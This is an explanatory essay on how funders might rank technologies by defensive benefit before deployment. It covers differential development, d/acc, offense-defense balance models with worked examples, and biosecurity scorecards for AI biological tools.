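# Ranking Technologies by Defensive Benefit Before Deployment

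## What is being ranked, and why before deployment?

Differential technology development means changing the timing of technologies so that risk-reducing ones arrive before risk-increasing ones. The idea grew out of doubts that bans work. If enough people want a technology, somebody will probably build it, but governments, companies and philanthropists can still influence how soon. A vaccine that is ready when a new virus appears does far more good than the same vaccine two years later. Anyone who wants to act on this idea has to judge which technologies will help defenders more than attackers, often while those technologies are still prototypes or grant proposals.

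### Differential development and d/acc

The term "differential technological development" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that lessen the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant doing more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Bostrom also wanted to promote surveillance, because it makes regulation easier to enforce, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), partly because it could shorten the wait for defenses against self-replicating nanomachines. Those choices look odder today. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the passage and suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential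 development.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, 2022) restated the idea for people who fund and regulate research. It considers how the technologies in a portfolio raise or lower each other's risks, whereas earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly considered one technology at a time. Sandbrink et al. (2024) published a peer-reviewed version as *Risk-sensitive innovation*, but the old name has remained in use.

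The group distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which Sandberg explains with examples in a separate book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when it cuts a fossil-fuel power plant's emissions. A defensive technology leaves the risky thing basically as it is and reduces the danger from it, as seat belts do for cars. A substitute technology provides the same benefit by less dangerous means, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The categories are not sharply separated (a seat belt is part of a car), and knowing a technology's type is not enough to tell how much good it does.

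Smokestacks and car crashes don't involve an enemy, though. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, calls tools against deliberate disruption "narrowly defensive" and treats them as a subset of a broader class that includes fire sprinklers. Measures based on attackers' and defenders' costs suit only the narrow class.

Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider public and added a political condition. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He called his alternative d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favor defense and spread power instead of concentrating it. The "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. He argues that open societies can survive without a strong protector where defense is easy, and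 his standard example is mountainous Switzerland. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) asks for tools that keep people safe without assuming that the good side, or the good AI, is in charge.

Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, whereas Buterin at first focused almost entirely on speeding up the beneficial ones. Critics in AI safety told him that if very capable AI was only a few years off, there would be no time to build all the defenses. Buterin takes this objection seriously in his second essay, where he supports legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

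The two programmes can rank the same technologies differently. Surveillance does well on Bostrom's 2002 criteria but badly on Buterin's, because it usually strengthens whoever already runs the state. So anyone comparing scores first needs to settle whether concentrated power counts as a harm.

### Defining the balance and the benefit

Both programmes lean on the offense-defense balance. A workable definition is a ratio of costs: what an attacker must spend to reach an objective, divided by what a defender must spend to prevent it. A value above 1 favors defense. Suppose breaking into a company's network costs a criminal $20,000 and keeping that criminal out costs the company $100,000. The balance is 0.2. If a new security tool triples the criminal's cost and leaves the company's unchanged, the balance rises to 0.6. Attackers still have the advantage, and yet the tool has helped. (The ratio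 also depends on who is fighting whom, so a technology may have several.)

Writers on the subject use different ratios. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models the stock of safe capabilities divided by the stock of offensive ones. In this model, large organizations hold the newest capabilities, and small, potentially dangerous ones trail behind. Faster science widens the gap between them, so the ratio improves even when science produces many more offensive capabilities than defensive ones. This still holds if AI gives small groups early access to some, but not all, of the new capabilities. The model is useful for thinking about the pace of science in general, but its ratio measures capabilities rather than costs, and one cheap attack that nobody can afford to stop may outweigh many defenses.

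Even the cost ratio is not quite what a funder needs. It describes the state of a contest, and a funder wants to know what difference a grant would make to the harm people suffer. That quantity is the differential defensive benefit:

differential defensive benefit = Σ over threats of (expected harm without the technology's advancement − expected harm with it)

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Help to attackers needs no separate term, because it raises the expected harm with the technology deployed.

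Suppose a funder is considering a method for spotting new pathogens in sewage. Over ten years, the method would reduce expected deaths from natural outbreaks from 10,000 to 7,000. It would also raise expected deaths from deliberate attacks from 2,000 to 2,400, because the published details would help an attacker choose an agent that the sensors miss. The expected net benefit is 3,000 minus 400, or 2,600 lives saved.

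Adding up a technology's effects across threats also helps explain some old disagreements. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looks purely defensive if the only threat in the sum is a missile attack on the United States. But Nielsen recalls that many analysts worried that a shielded country would have less to fear from retaliation, would be more tempted to strike first, and might provoke the Soviet Union into acting rashly. The sum should also include the wars that could result, and people who estimate their probability differently will disagree even about whether the total is positive.

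### What others would build anyway

The figure of 2,600 lives is based on the assumption that nobody will ever build the sensor if this funder declines, which is rarely the right baseline. The baseline should be what would happen to attack and defense without the decision the funder is scoring, including what everyone else would do.

Sandberg discusses a strong version of this point, Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible unless research more or less stops. Buterin reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds, arguing that holding back is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead. If they are even roughly right, a technology that goes unfunded will usually still arrive, but later and from someone else. Wen (2024) quotes a passage in an overview of the strategy which adds that it matters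 who develops a technology, when and in what context, as well as whether anyone does.

Suppose another laboratory would finish the same sewage sensor three years later. If the benefit is spread evenly over the ten years, the grant adds only three years of it, saving 780 lives instead of 2,600, even though the sensor is unchanged.

The same reasoning needs care, because it can also make a dangerous technology look better. Bostrom relied on it in 2002 to argue for early superintelligence. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, he said, so it was better to get it first and have its help against nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that getting superintelligence early makes things worse if it helps offense more than defense. They disagree about the size of the harm on the "with" side, and showing that superintelligence is inevitable wouldn't resolve that.

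Inevitability is also a matter of degree. Sandberg reviews past attempts at control and finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision. Human reproductive cloning stayed rare largely because demand was low. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s mostly failed because anyone can copy code. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective. Even so, Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of partial measures, and suggests that public opposition has stopped or long delayed some commercially promising kinds of nuclear technology. A baseline is therefore an estimate made case by case, with a date and a probability.

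The ranking should also account for other funders. Sandberg thinks differential development has an advantage because a protective project needs only one backer. If nine foundations wrongly reject it, the tenth can still fund it. The tenth foundation should therefore rank neglected projects higher, and projects with several eager backers lower, than their merits alone suggest.

### Labeling, scoring and ordering

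Picking defensive technologies can mean any of three tasks. Labeling puts a technology into a category, such as "defensive". Scoring estimates its benefit against a baseline. Ordering decides which of several projects to fund first.

Most of the public argument is about whether to label a technology defensive or offensive, and people don't come to agree. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them obviously offensive, because they might let a company or a government influence a person's mind. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who withholds it from the other side. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives an example from AI safety. Research that makes AI models harder to trick into misbehaving protects the public from criminals, but it would equally protect a dictator's monitoring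 system from citizens trying to get around it.

Buterin concedes that any sorting of technologies into offensive, defensive and neutral will be imperfect, and that a technology may play different roles over different time horizons. He compares "defense" to "freedom", a word that remains useful even though people disagree about exactly what it covers. This is a fair argument for the principle, but it is little help to a funder choosing among thirty proposals that all clearly count as defensive.

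Scores bring us closer to a funding order, but they do not determine one by themselves. Suppose the sewage sensor saves 780 lives and costs $10 million, while an air-filtering project saves 600 and costs $2 million. The sensor has the higher score, but the filters save nearly four times as many lives per dollar. Projects may also overlap. If the filters prevent many of the outbreaks that the sensor would have caught, funding one lowers the value of the other.

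Evaluators can also order projects without scoring them first. Buterin's "deep funding" scheme, which he designed for open-source software and other public goods, asks jurors whether project A or project B contributed more to some outcome, and by how much. He prefers such local questions because people handle global ones badly. In a study he cites, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Pairwise comparison avoids that failure, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that jurors share about how a technology will turn out.

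### Why judge so early?

The usual argument for ranking technologies before deployment is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology. While a technology is young, people could still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge 1980, quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

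Sandberg's chapter argues that safety technologies often do little when engineers add them late. One example is permissive action links, the coded locks that guard nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, which date from the 1960s. The American military resented them and was slow to put them into practice, and the codes may have been all zeros for years. The benefits of early support can also compound. The price of solar modules has dropped by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so early buyers made panels cheaper for everyone after them.

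The dilemma is not absolute. *Differential technology development* (2022) says in its working-paper abstract that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Low-emission energy is the obvious example. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who controls how fast a technology scales up, assuming that harms are at least as hard to mitigate at larger scale. Scaling up slowly gives more time to learn about the risks and reduce them. Where a regulator can slow the scale-up, a mistaken early ranking does less harm.

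As Genus and Stirling stress, Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, rather than try harder to forecast. That meant small units, short lead times, low fixed costs and several options open at once. For a funder, this suggests treating any ranking as provisional and, when two projects score similarly, preferring the one that is easier to abandon.

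People have sometimes badly misjudged how a technology would be used or what effect it would have. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg argues that unreliable foresight is still sometimes good enough, and he names three conditions, any one of which makes foresight easier.

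- The risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that people could anticipate the destructiveness of a nuclear bomb long before anyone built one.
- The technology improves in increments. Steadily falling prices for DNA sequencing let observers predict that keeping one's genome private would become nearly impossible, and the growth of language models let them predict new kinds of scams.
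- The technology spreads slowly or under control, so that people can watch its effects and respond, as happened with car safety.

These conditions are sensible, but they are not enough to support a ranking. People could foresee the bomb, the scams and the loss of genetic privacy, but that does not mean anyone could have estimated the size of a defensive benefit equally well. Slow diffusion helps people learn during deployment, which is too late for a decision about the first grant. Much of AI is also general-purpose and works through a chain of indirect effects, and Sandberg notes that each of these makes a technology harder to evaluate.

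The writing on differential development has turned all this into principles and checklists. Sandberg's checklist favors protective technologies that are simple, act directly on the problem, spread easily, respond to research funding and can themselves be made safe. It has no scale, weights or rule for judging a project that does well on one item and badly on another. Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as a way to generate options that others then assess more fully. Nielsen asks for regular re-evaluation by independent and varied judges, and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

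Later authors still treat the ordering as unfinished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defenses will be good enough in every domain where a catastrophic attack is possible, and its open research questions include which domains need defensive technology most and which interventions matter most within them. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, written for the crypto funding platform Gitcoin, Owocki (2026) says that d/acc has a philosophy and now needs mapping, vetting and capital. Anyone who wants a tested ranking procedure has to look outside this literature, in fields such as expert elicitation, security testing and decision analysis.

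## Can a technology have a single offense-defense score?

Any ranking of technologies by defensive benefit assumes that "favors defense" is a property of a technology, roughly as its price is. Scholars of war have debated for decades whether this is true. Most of them were thinking of tanks and fortifications, but their objections also apply to software and vaccines, and some are serious enough to change what form a score should take.

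The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998) that analysts can quantify the balance if they specify which countries it describes. They use the same cost ratio, applied to the forces on each side of a fight for territory. If a country needs $3 billion worth of troops to take a province that its neighbor guards with $1 billion worth, the balance is 3:1. That ratio applies only to those two countries and that objective. If the attacker wants the whole country, the defender may have to spread its troops thinly, and the balance could drop to 1:1.

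Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, and they treat the advantage of striking first separately. A funder can't set that advantage aside so easily, as the worries about Reagan's missile shield showed.

Analysts still use the offense-defense framework. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply four indicators derived from it (cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment) to drones in the defense of Taiwan. Their conclusion is conditional even for one island and one likely attacker: drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an invading force and complicating its logistics, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine.

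### How forces are used

In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (2001) proposes that the offense-defense balance depends mainly on the strategic and tactical choices armies make. He reports that this theory outperforms the orthodox one, which focuses on technology. Biddle's *Military Power* argues that a technological change can have opposite effects depending on how armies use their forces.

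Biddle tested this on three campaigns that seemed to suit the rival theories, according to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book. In 1918 a German army broke through on the Somme, in a war famous for machine guns and barbed wire. In 1944 a British army with plenty of tanks failed to break out of Normandy. The third campaign was the Gulf War of 1991. Biddle also used statistics and computer simulation, and in each test force employment explained the results better than equipment or numbers did.

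The argument came up again in Ukraine. Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, describes months of commentary in which stalled Russian assaults seemed to herald an age of defense dominance. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces retook much of Kharkiv province within weeks, and the weapons had hardly changed since the summer. (Scholars disagree about how to classify whole historical periods, too.)

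Biddle's evidence may only partly carry over to a funder's list, because it comes from land battles between armies, where skill in using cover and coordinating different arms matters a great deal. An air filter in a ventilation duct requires much less skill from its owner, so its effect should vary less from user to user. An intrusion detector that produces a thousand alerts a day is more like a tank, because somebody has to know how to use it. Not everybody accepts that human choices outweigh everything else. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that the offense-defense balance is meaningful when technology is considered in its geographical setting.

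Glaser and Kaufmann's approach can address part of Biddle's objection by including force employment in the estimate. But an estimate that assumes people use the technology well will be wrong for those who use it badly. A funder wants to know about real hospitals and criminals, so the estimate should be based on how skilled they are.

### Two rivals, two balances

A burglary has an obvious attacker, but a conflict between rival states often doesn't. In that case, each pair of states has two offense-defense balances, one for each direction of attack.

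Take two imaginary countries, Arland and Borland. Arland would have to spend $3 billion to seize a province that Borland can hold for $1 billion, so that balance is 3:1. Borland could attack Arland for $1 billion, and stopping the attack would cost Arland $6 billion, so the balance in the other direction is 1:6. Multiplying them gives a compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2

The product also equals Arland's cost of attacking divided by its cost of defending (3/6), times the same ratio for Borland (1/1). Whenever the product is below 1, attacking costs less than defending for at least one of the rivals. Here that rival is Arland, which might strike first even though its attack is expensive, because waiting would cost twice as much. The 3:1 ratio alone would suggest that Arland was safely deterred.

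Suppose Arland now builds a wall along all its borders, and the wall cuts the cost of stopping Borland from $6 billion to $1 billion. The second balance improves to 1:1, the compound balance rises to 3:1, and Arland no longer has a reason to strike first. So far, the wall works as a defensive technology.

But Arland has another neighbor, Corland, which owns a stock of contagious pathogens. Corland has never used them, because an outbreak would spread back across the border and it can't afford to protect its own people. A wall that stops nearly all traffic would keep the outbreak from spreading back. If the compound balance between Arland and Corland falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of Arland's two compound balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4. By that measure, the wall leaves Arland in an offense-dominant position.

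The story assumes an implausibly tight wall, and an alliance with Corland might remove the danger more cheaply than any technology. The average is also arbitrary because it gives a border war and an epidemic the same weight. The differential defensive benefit avoids averaging by adding up the change in expected harm across threats. It would still count against the wall if the wall added more expected harm from epidemics than it prevented from invasions, and an evaluator who had only thought about Borland would miss that.

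### The same tool at different levels of investment

The balance can also change when the rivals, their skills and their aims stay the same. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides invest more.

They start with a contest success function, a formula that gives the success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

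Success S, measured for example in territory taken or data stolen, is a function of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. A single cost ratio summarizes this function, sometimes misleadingly, because the ratio can change with the scale of investment. If $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, the amount needed to beat $2 million of defense may be more or less than $6 million. A wall along half a border is worth far less than half as much as a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap.

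Their software example is simple enough to work through by hand. A program contains N flaws, and attacker and defender both hunt for them. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender doesn't is a zero-day, which the attacker can exploit because nobody has fixed it. One unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. The expected number of zero-days is then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

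The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Attacker effort needed for one expected zero-day, divided by defender effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.11 |

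Suppose both sides get an AI tool that doubles the number of flaws they can find. The tool favors offense if both started at a level of 2, because the attacker's expected haul rises from 1.6 to 2.4. It favors defense if both started at 4, because the haul falls from 2.4 to 1.6. The last column is the cost ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe use its inverse, so their higher numbers favor offense.

At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so each increase in effort gives the attacker more gaps to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. But the number of flaws is finite, so once the defender has found most of them, few remain that only the attacker knows about. They call this defensive saturation.

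They get the same pattern for ground invasions. Suppose there are ten places to attack, and each defender can stop two attackers. One unit is the largest force that fits at one place. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates. When both armies have 2 units, the defender has 0.2 units at each place. The attacker sends 1 unit to each of two places, and 0.6 units get through at each, for a total of 1.2. When both have 5 units, the defender has 0.5 units at each place, which is enough to stop the largest force that fits there, so none get through.

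Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full defensive coverage of any one point must stop nearly all attacks there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, the overall attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it succeeds at none.

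Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, then on average 2 of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100. More missiles get through as the attack grows, even if the defender matches the attacker missile for missile. The ship also can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so saturation is more plausible for defensive swarms, though Garfinkel and Dafoe call it far from certain.

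This matters for ranking because a technology can shift the balance just by making an existing activity cheaper. AI and robotics may matter at least as much by multiplying the number of drones in the air or flaws discovered as by creating new weapons or changing how existing ones work, which are the effects people usually look for. Whether the increase helps defenders depends on how many there were to begin with.

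The software model assumes that no new flaws appear, although programmers add them all the time, and it treats the contest as a single round. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar automated tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender even at low effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined several such changes to the model and found that the basic mechanism still held, but they called the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. A funder could reasonably use the model to look for a possible change of sign, but not to estimate the exact level at which it happens.

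### One contest or the whole internet

In the model, a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and thousands of organizations have to install it, which some do the same day and others never do. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) bases its argument on this kind of difference. Large, complex computer systems give attackers an advantage because they contain more flaws than anyone can find, but organizations can check their software before release, scan for weaknesses and keep programs up to date. Slayton attributes the attackers' seemingly inherent advantage mostly to poor management by defenders and to attackers' often simpler goals.

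Slayton also redefines the balance, comparing the value of an attack minus its cost with the value of defense minus its cost. Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Besides breaking into the computers, the attackers needed detailed knowledge of how the Iranians ran the centrifuges. Much of that knowledge is the kind engineers never write down, so the attackers needed expensive human spying. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the program by less than three months.

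That outcome favors defense if judged by cost ratio alone. But each side valued winning far more than what it had to spend, so the expense did not deter the attack. A high cost ratio therefore doesn't guarantee a low probability of attack, and a funder has to estimate that probability too.

Slayton concludes that it only makes sense to discuss the balance for specific operations between specific adversaries. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, agrees that such contests are worth studying but thinks that studying them misses the largest problem. He compares drawing conclusions about the whole internet from Stuxnet to studying the global car industry through Rolls-Royce. He distinguishes five frameworks. The narrowest covers one system facing a threat. Three others cover one attacker against one defender, day-to-day operations between adversaries,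 and campaigns between states. The widest covers every attacker and defender on the internet.

The balance in a single contest can differ from the balance across the whole system because attackers reuse their work. In the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, one compromised supplier exposed about 18,000 companies. Log4j, software used in hundreds of millions of devices, turned out in 2021 to have a serious flaw. A well-run bank could patch its own copies and win its own contest while many of its suppliers stayed vulnerable. The problem is worse when many machines share the same software. Healey cites simulations in which cascading failures became far more likely once a single exploitable flaw was present in 43 percent of machines. By the same logic, a security product that protects each customer well could make the whole system more fragile if nearly everyone installs it and it has a flaw of its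 own.

Defenders can also use scale. Healey's examples include Windows Update, which patches millions of computers through one channel, and end-to-end encryption. These system-wide effects may be most of the benefit when a funder gives away a tool, but Slayton's narrower question is more useful to someone protecting a single nuclear plant.

System-wide advantage is hard to measure, though Healey suggests several indicators, including how long zero-days survive, how profitable cybercrime is and how quickly victims detect intruders. Detection times can fall even when defenses haven't improved, because ransomware operators reveal themselves to victims to demand payment. This may explain part of the change between 2016, when nearly 70 percent of breaches took months or longer to detect, and 2020, when about the same share were discovered within days.

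An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by estimating how a technology would change the offense-defense balance instead of estimating the balance itself. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus on whether cyberspace currently favors offense, so it examines only how AI might shift the balance. This approach suits a funder, but the evaluator still needs to know the starting point, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model it determines the direction of the change.

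### Fixed roles and a usable score

Defenders of scoring have a good reply to part of this. Many of the threats that worry them most come from lone attackers or small groups, such as a terrorist trying to start a pandemic. The terrorist has no cities to defend, and the defenders wouldn't use a pandemic as a weapon against the terrorist, so there is only one balance to estimate. Stockpiling protective masks also won't start an arms race with the terrorist.

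The scaling problem also becomes easier. If the attacker's effort stays constant, more defensive effort in the software model reduces the expected number of zero-days at every level until none are left. The sign changes only when both sides' efforts grow. So a score for better masks against a lone attacker with fixed means is fairly reliable. It is less reliable if the same technology, or AI more generally, gives the loner abilities that only a well-staffed laboratory used to have. The reply also covers only this class of threat. States may stockpile the same masks, and a state planning to use a pathogen would want its own soldiers to have them.

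A single number for a technology, covering all its uses, is therefore too much to ask for. A more modest kind of score is possible. "This AI tool for finding software flaws favors defense" is too vague for anyone to check. Compare "In 2027, with both sides spending about what they spend now, giving this tool to regional hospitals will reduce successful ransomware attacks by criminal gangs." That statement could turn out to be wrong, which is a point in its favor. It specifies five things:

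- the threat, because a tool that stops ransomware may do nothing about spying
- the attacker, because a gang and an intelligence agency differ in skill, patience and what they will pay to succeed
- the defender, because a hospital that takes six months to install a patch gets little from finding the flaw early
- the level of investment on each side, because the same tool can help attackers at one level and defenders at another
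- the date, because skills, spending and the stock of unpatched machines all change.

Filling in these entries will often produce several scores for one technology. If they all have the same sign, the funder can add up the benefits with some confidence. If the sign changes within the range of spending that experts consider plausible, an average would hide that change, which is the exercise's most useful finding. The funder would do better to keep both scores and find out which spending estimate is more accurate.

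## Which criteria do the proposed scorecards use?

A scorecard is a list of criteria that an evaluator rates for each technology, usually on a short scale such as low, medium and high. Sandberg's checklist would be a scorecard if it had a scale and a rule for reaching a verdict. Most existing scorecards come from biosecurity, where governments and laboratories wanted to know which capabilities to restrict. These scorecards rate danger but not defensive value, so a funder who used one to choose projects would give the top score to a harmless technology even if it had no defensive value.

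### Tucker's two-stage framework

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, proposed a "decision framework" in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012). The evaluator starts by rating the risk of misuse as low, medium or high on four criteria:

- accessibility, or how easily someone could buy or otherwise obtain the technology
- ease of misuse, which depends on how much expertise and hands-on know-how an attacker would need
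- the magnitude of the harm that misuse could cause
- imminence, or how soon somebody could misuse it.

If the overall risk is low, the technology needs no new controls for now. If it is medium or high, the evaluator then rates governability, meaning how well controls would work. Governability depends on whether the technology is equipment, software or knowledge, how mature it is, how fast it is advancing, whether it draws on several converging fields, and how far it has spread internationally. Laws and export controls are realistic for a governable technology, while the options for one that is hard to govern are mostly guidelines and professional norms.

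In the book, specialists applied the framework to fourteen contemporary technologies, including protein engineering and aerosol vaccines. Most people would consider an aerosol vaccine defensive, but knowing how to deliver it through the air could also help an attacker. The risk rating covers only how a technology could help an attacker. The evaluator considers its benefits later, when weighing the drawbacks of a proposed control.

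The governability rating can still be useful to funders. If a dangerous technology is hard to control, it will probably arrive whatever they do, which strengthens the case for paying for a defense against it.

### The National Academies' order

The US National Academies looked at synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with newly designed or rearranged genetic parts. In *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), an expert committee listed about a dozen things an attacker might do with it. The committee rated its concern about each one, in five steps from low to high, on four factors:

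- usability of the technology, including its cost, ease of use and rate of development
- usability as a weapon, including production, delivery, the number of likely casualties and how predictable the results would be
- requirements of actors, meaning the expertise, resources and size of organization an attacker would need
- potential for mitigation, meaning how well the authorities could prevent an attack, recognize it, trace it and deal with the consequences.

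The committee then judged each capability as a whole, without a formula. It was most concerned about re-creating known disease-causing viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and engineering microbes to make harmful chemicals inside the body. Making existing viruses more dangerous ranked in the middle. Re-creating known bacteria and designing entirely new pathogens ranked lower, since both were technically much harder in 2018.

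Potential for mitigation measures how well existing defenses would cope with an attack, not the defensive benefit of a new technology. The rating doesn't count ways synthetic biology could improve those defenses, such as by speeding up vaccine development. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe the committee's framework as a way to understand which features of a new capability make misuse more worrying. This is useful for finding gaps in defenses, because a new defense probably adds most where an attack is easy and mitigation is poor.

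The Academies have since moved closer to a comparison with a baseline. Their 2025 report on AI in the life sciences, as described in *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026), assesses "capability uplift", the increase or change in biosecurity risk that comes from AI-enabled tools. A tool that only repeats what biologists can already do would have little uplift, even if its subject is alarming. The concept would be just as useful for rating defenses.

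### Scoring 57 biological tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. It covers specialized AI, such as models that design proteins or predict a pathogen's properties. The team found 1,131 tools in eight categories and narrowed them down to 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They rated these tools on their capabilities relevant to misuse and on their maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into a composite score.

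The capability scale runs from "very low" to "critical", and a tool's place on it depends partly on which properties of a pathogen it could help someone alter (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*). The composite score puts each tool in one of three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as Red (high concern), 15 as Amber (case-by-case follow-up) and 29 as needing no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that 8 of the 13 Red tools were fully open source.

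Several of the Red tools could have uses such as predicting which mutations would help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system, which would also be useful to vaccine developers. Many of the Red tools might also belong on a list of the most useful tools for pandemic defense. The Index has no column for defensive benefit, so a funder can learn from a Red rating that a tool is dangerous, but not whether it is also valuable.

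Carter and Butchello call the Index's rubric a helpful starting point and build their own four-level scheme. The lowest level includes, for example, a model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave. They also advise developers to consider a higher level for models that can produce designs unlike anything in nature or that work across many organisms.

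The Index counts availability toward a tool's risk score, whereas Carter and Butchello rate the tool first and then decide how available it should be. Anyone may download a level 1 model. At level 4, only identified users with a specific project get the full model, while other users with a good reason may access it through a web service that the developer monitors. Rating the tool first is more practical for a funder, who can attach release conditions to a grant. The same prototype might deserve different scores under different release plans.

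*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its tiers on a combination of capability, accessibility and the consequences of misuse. It describes them as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system. It also treats risk as dependent on context, because the same capability can support ordinary drug research or contribute to an attack.

### Rating the benefit as well

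Hanke and colleagues want institutions and funders to review some biological AI models before anyone builds them. A review would begin if developers could reasonably expect a model to have a dangerous capability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would then assess risk and benefit separately, combine the results into a composite score and recommend proportionate safeguards.

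Hanke and colleagues make a good case that many biological models can be judged before they exist, because they have a single purpose that their developers know from the start. EVEScape, for example, was built to predict viral mutations that escape immunity, and a reviewer could have seen both its use and its danger in the original plan. The argument is weaker for general-purpose AI, which often develops capabilities that nobody aimed for.

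On the risk side, reviewers would consider the number and severity of the model's dangerous capabilities, how many pathogens it would cover, how likely it would be to work, and whether it would go beyond models that are already openly available. On the benefit side, they would consider its contributions to treatments, vaccines, diagnostics and early warning, using indicators such as the time until the benefit arrives and the improvement over existing methods. They would also ask whether a less dangerous approach could achieve something comparable. Hanke and colleagues take these benefit factors from an earlier RAND proposal for laboratory research, and admit that criteria for benefit are much less developed than criteria for risk. Their framework has no numerical scale yet.

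For AI in general, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, propose six factors, each with two parts:

- raw capability potential: the breadth and depth of what the system can do
- accessibility and control: who can get access, and how complex their interactions with it can be
- adaptability: how easily people can modify the system or transfer its knowledge to another one
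- proliferation, diffusion and release methods: control over distribution, and how readily the system fits into other products
- safeguards and mitigations: technical safeguards, and monitoring and auditing
- sociotechnical context: geopolitical stability and the strength of regulation.

Corsi and colleagues derived their six factors from known offensive and defensive uses of AI, and consider most AI systems neutral. They apply all six to disinformation as an example. A model with broad knowledge can produce false stories on many subjects and also help detect them. A model that is easy to modify lets propagandists remove its filters and lets defenders adapt it quickly to new tactics. The analysis is thorough but doesn't establish which side gains more. The list has no scales, weights or designated raters, and they leave measurable indicators to future work. It is more useful as a checklist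 than as a way to compare two proposals.

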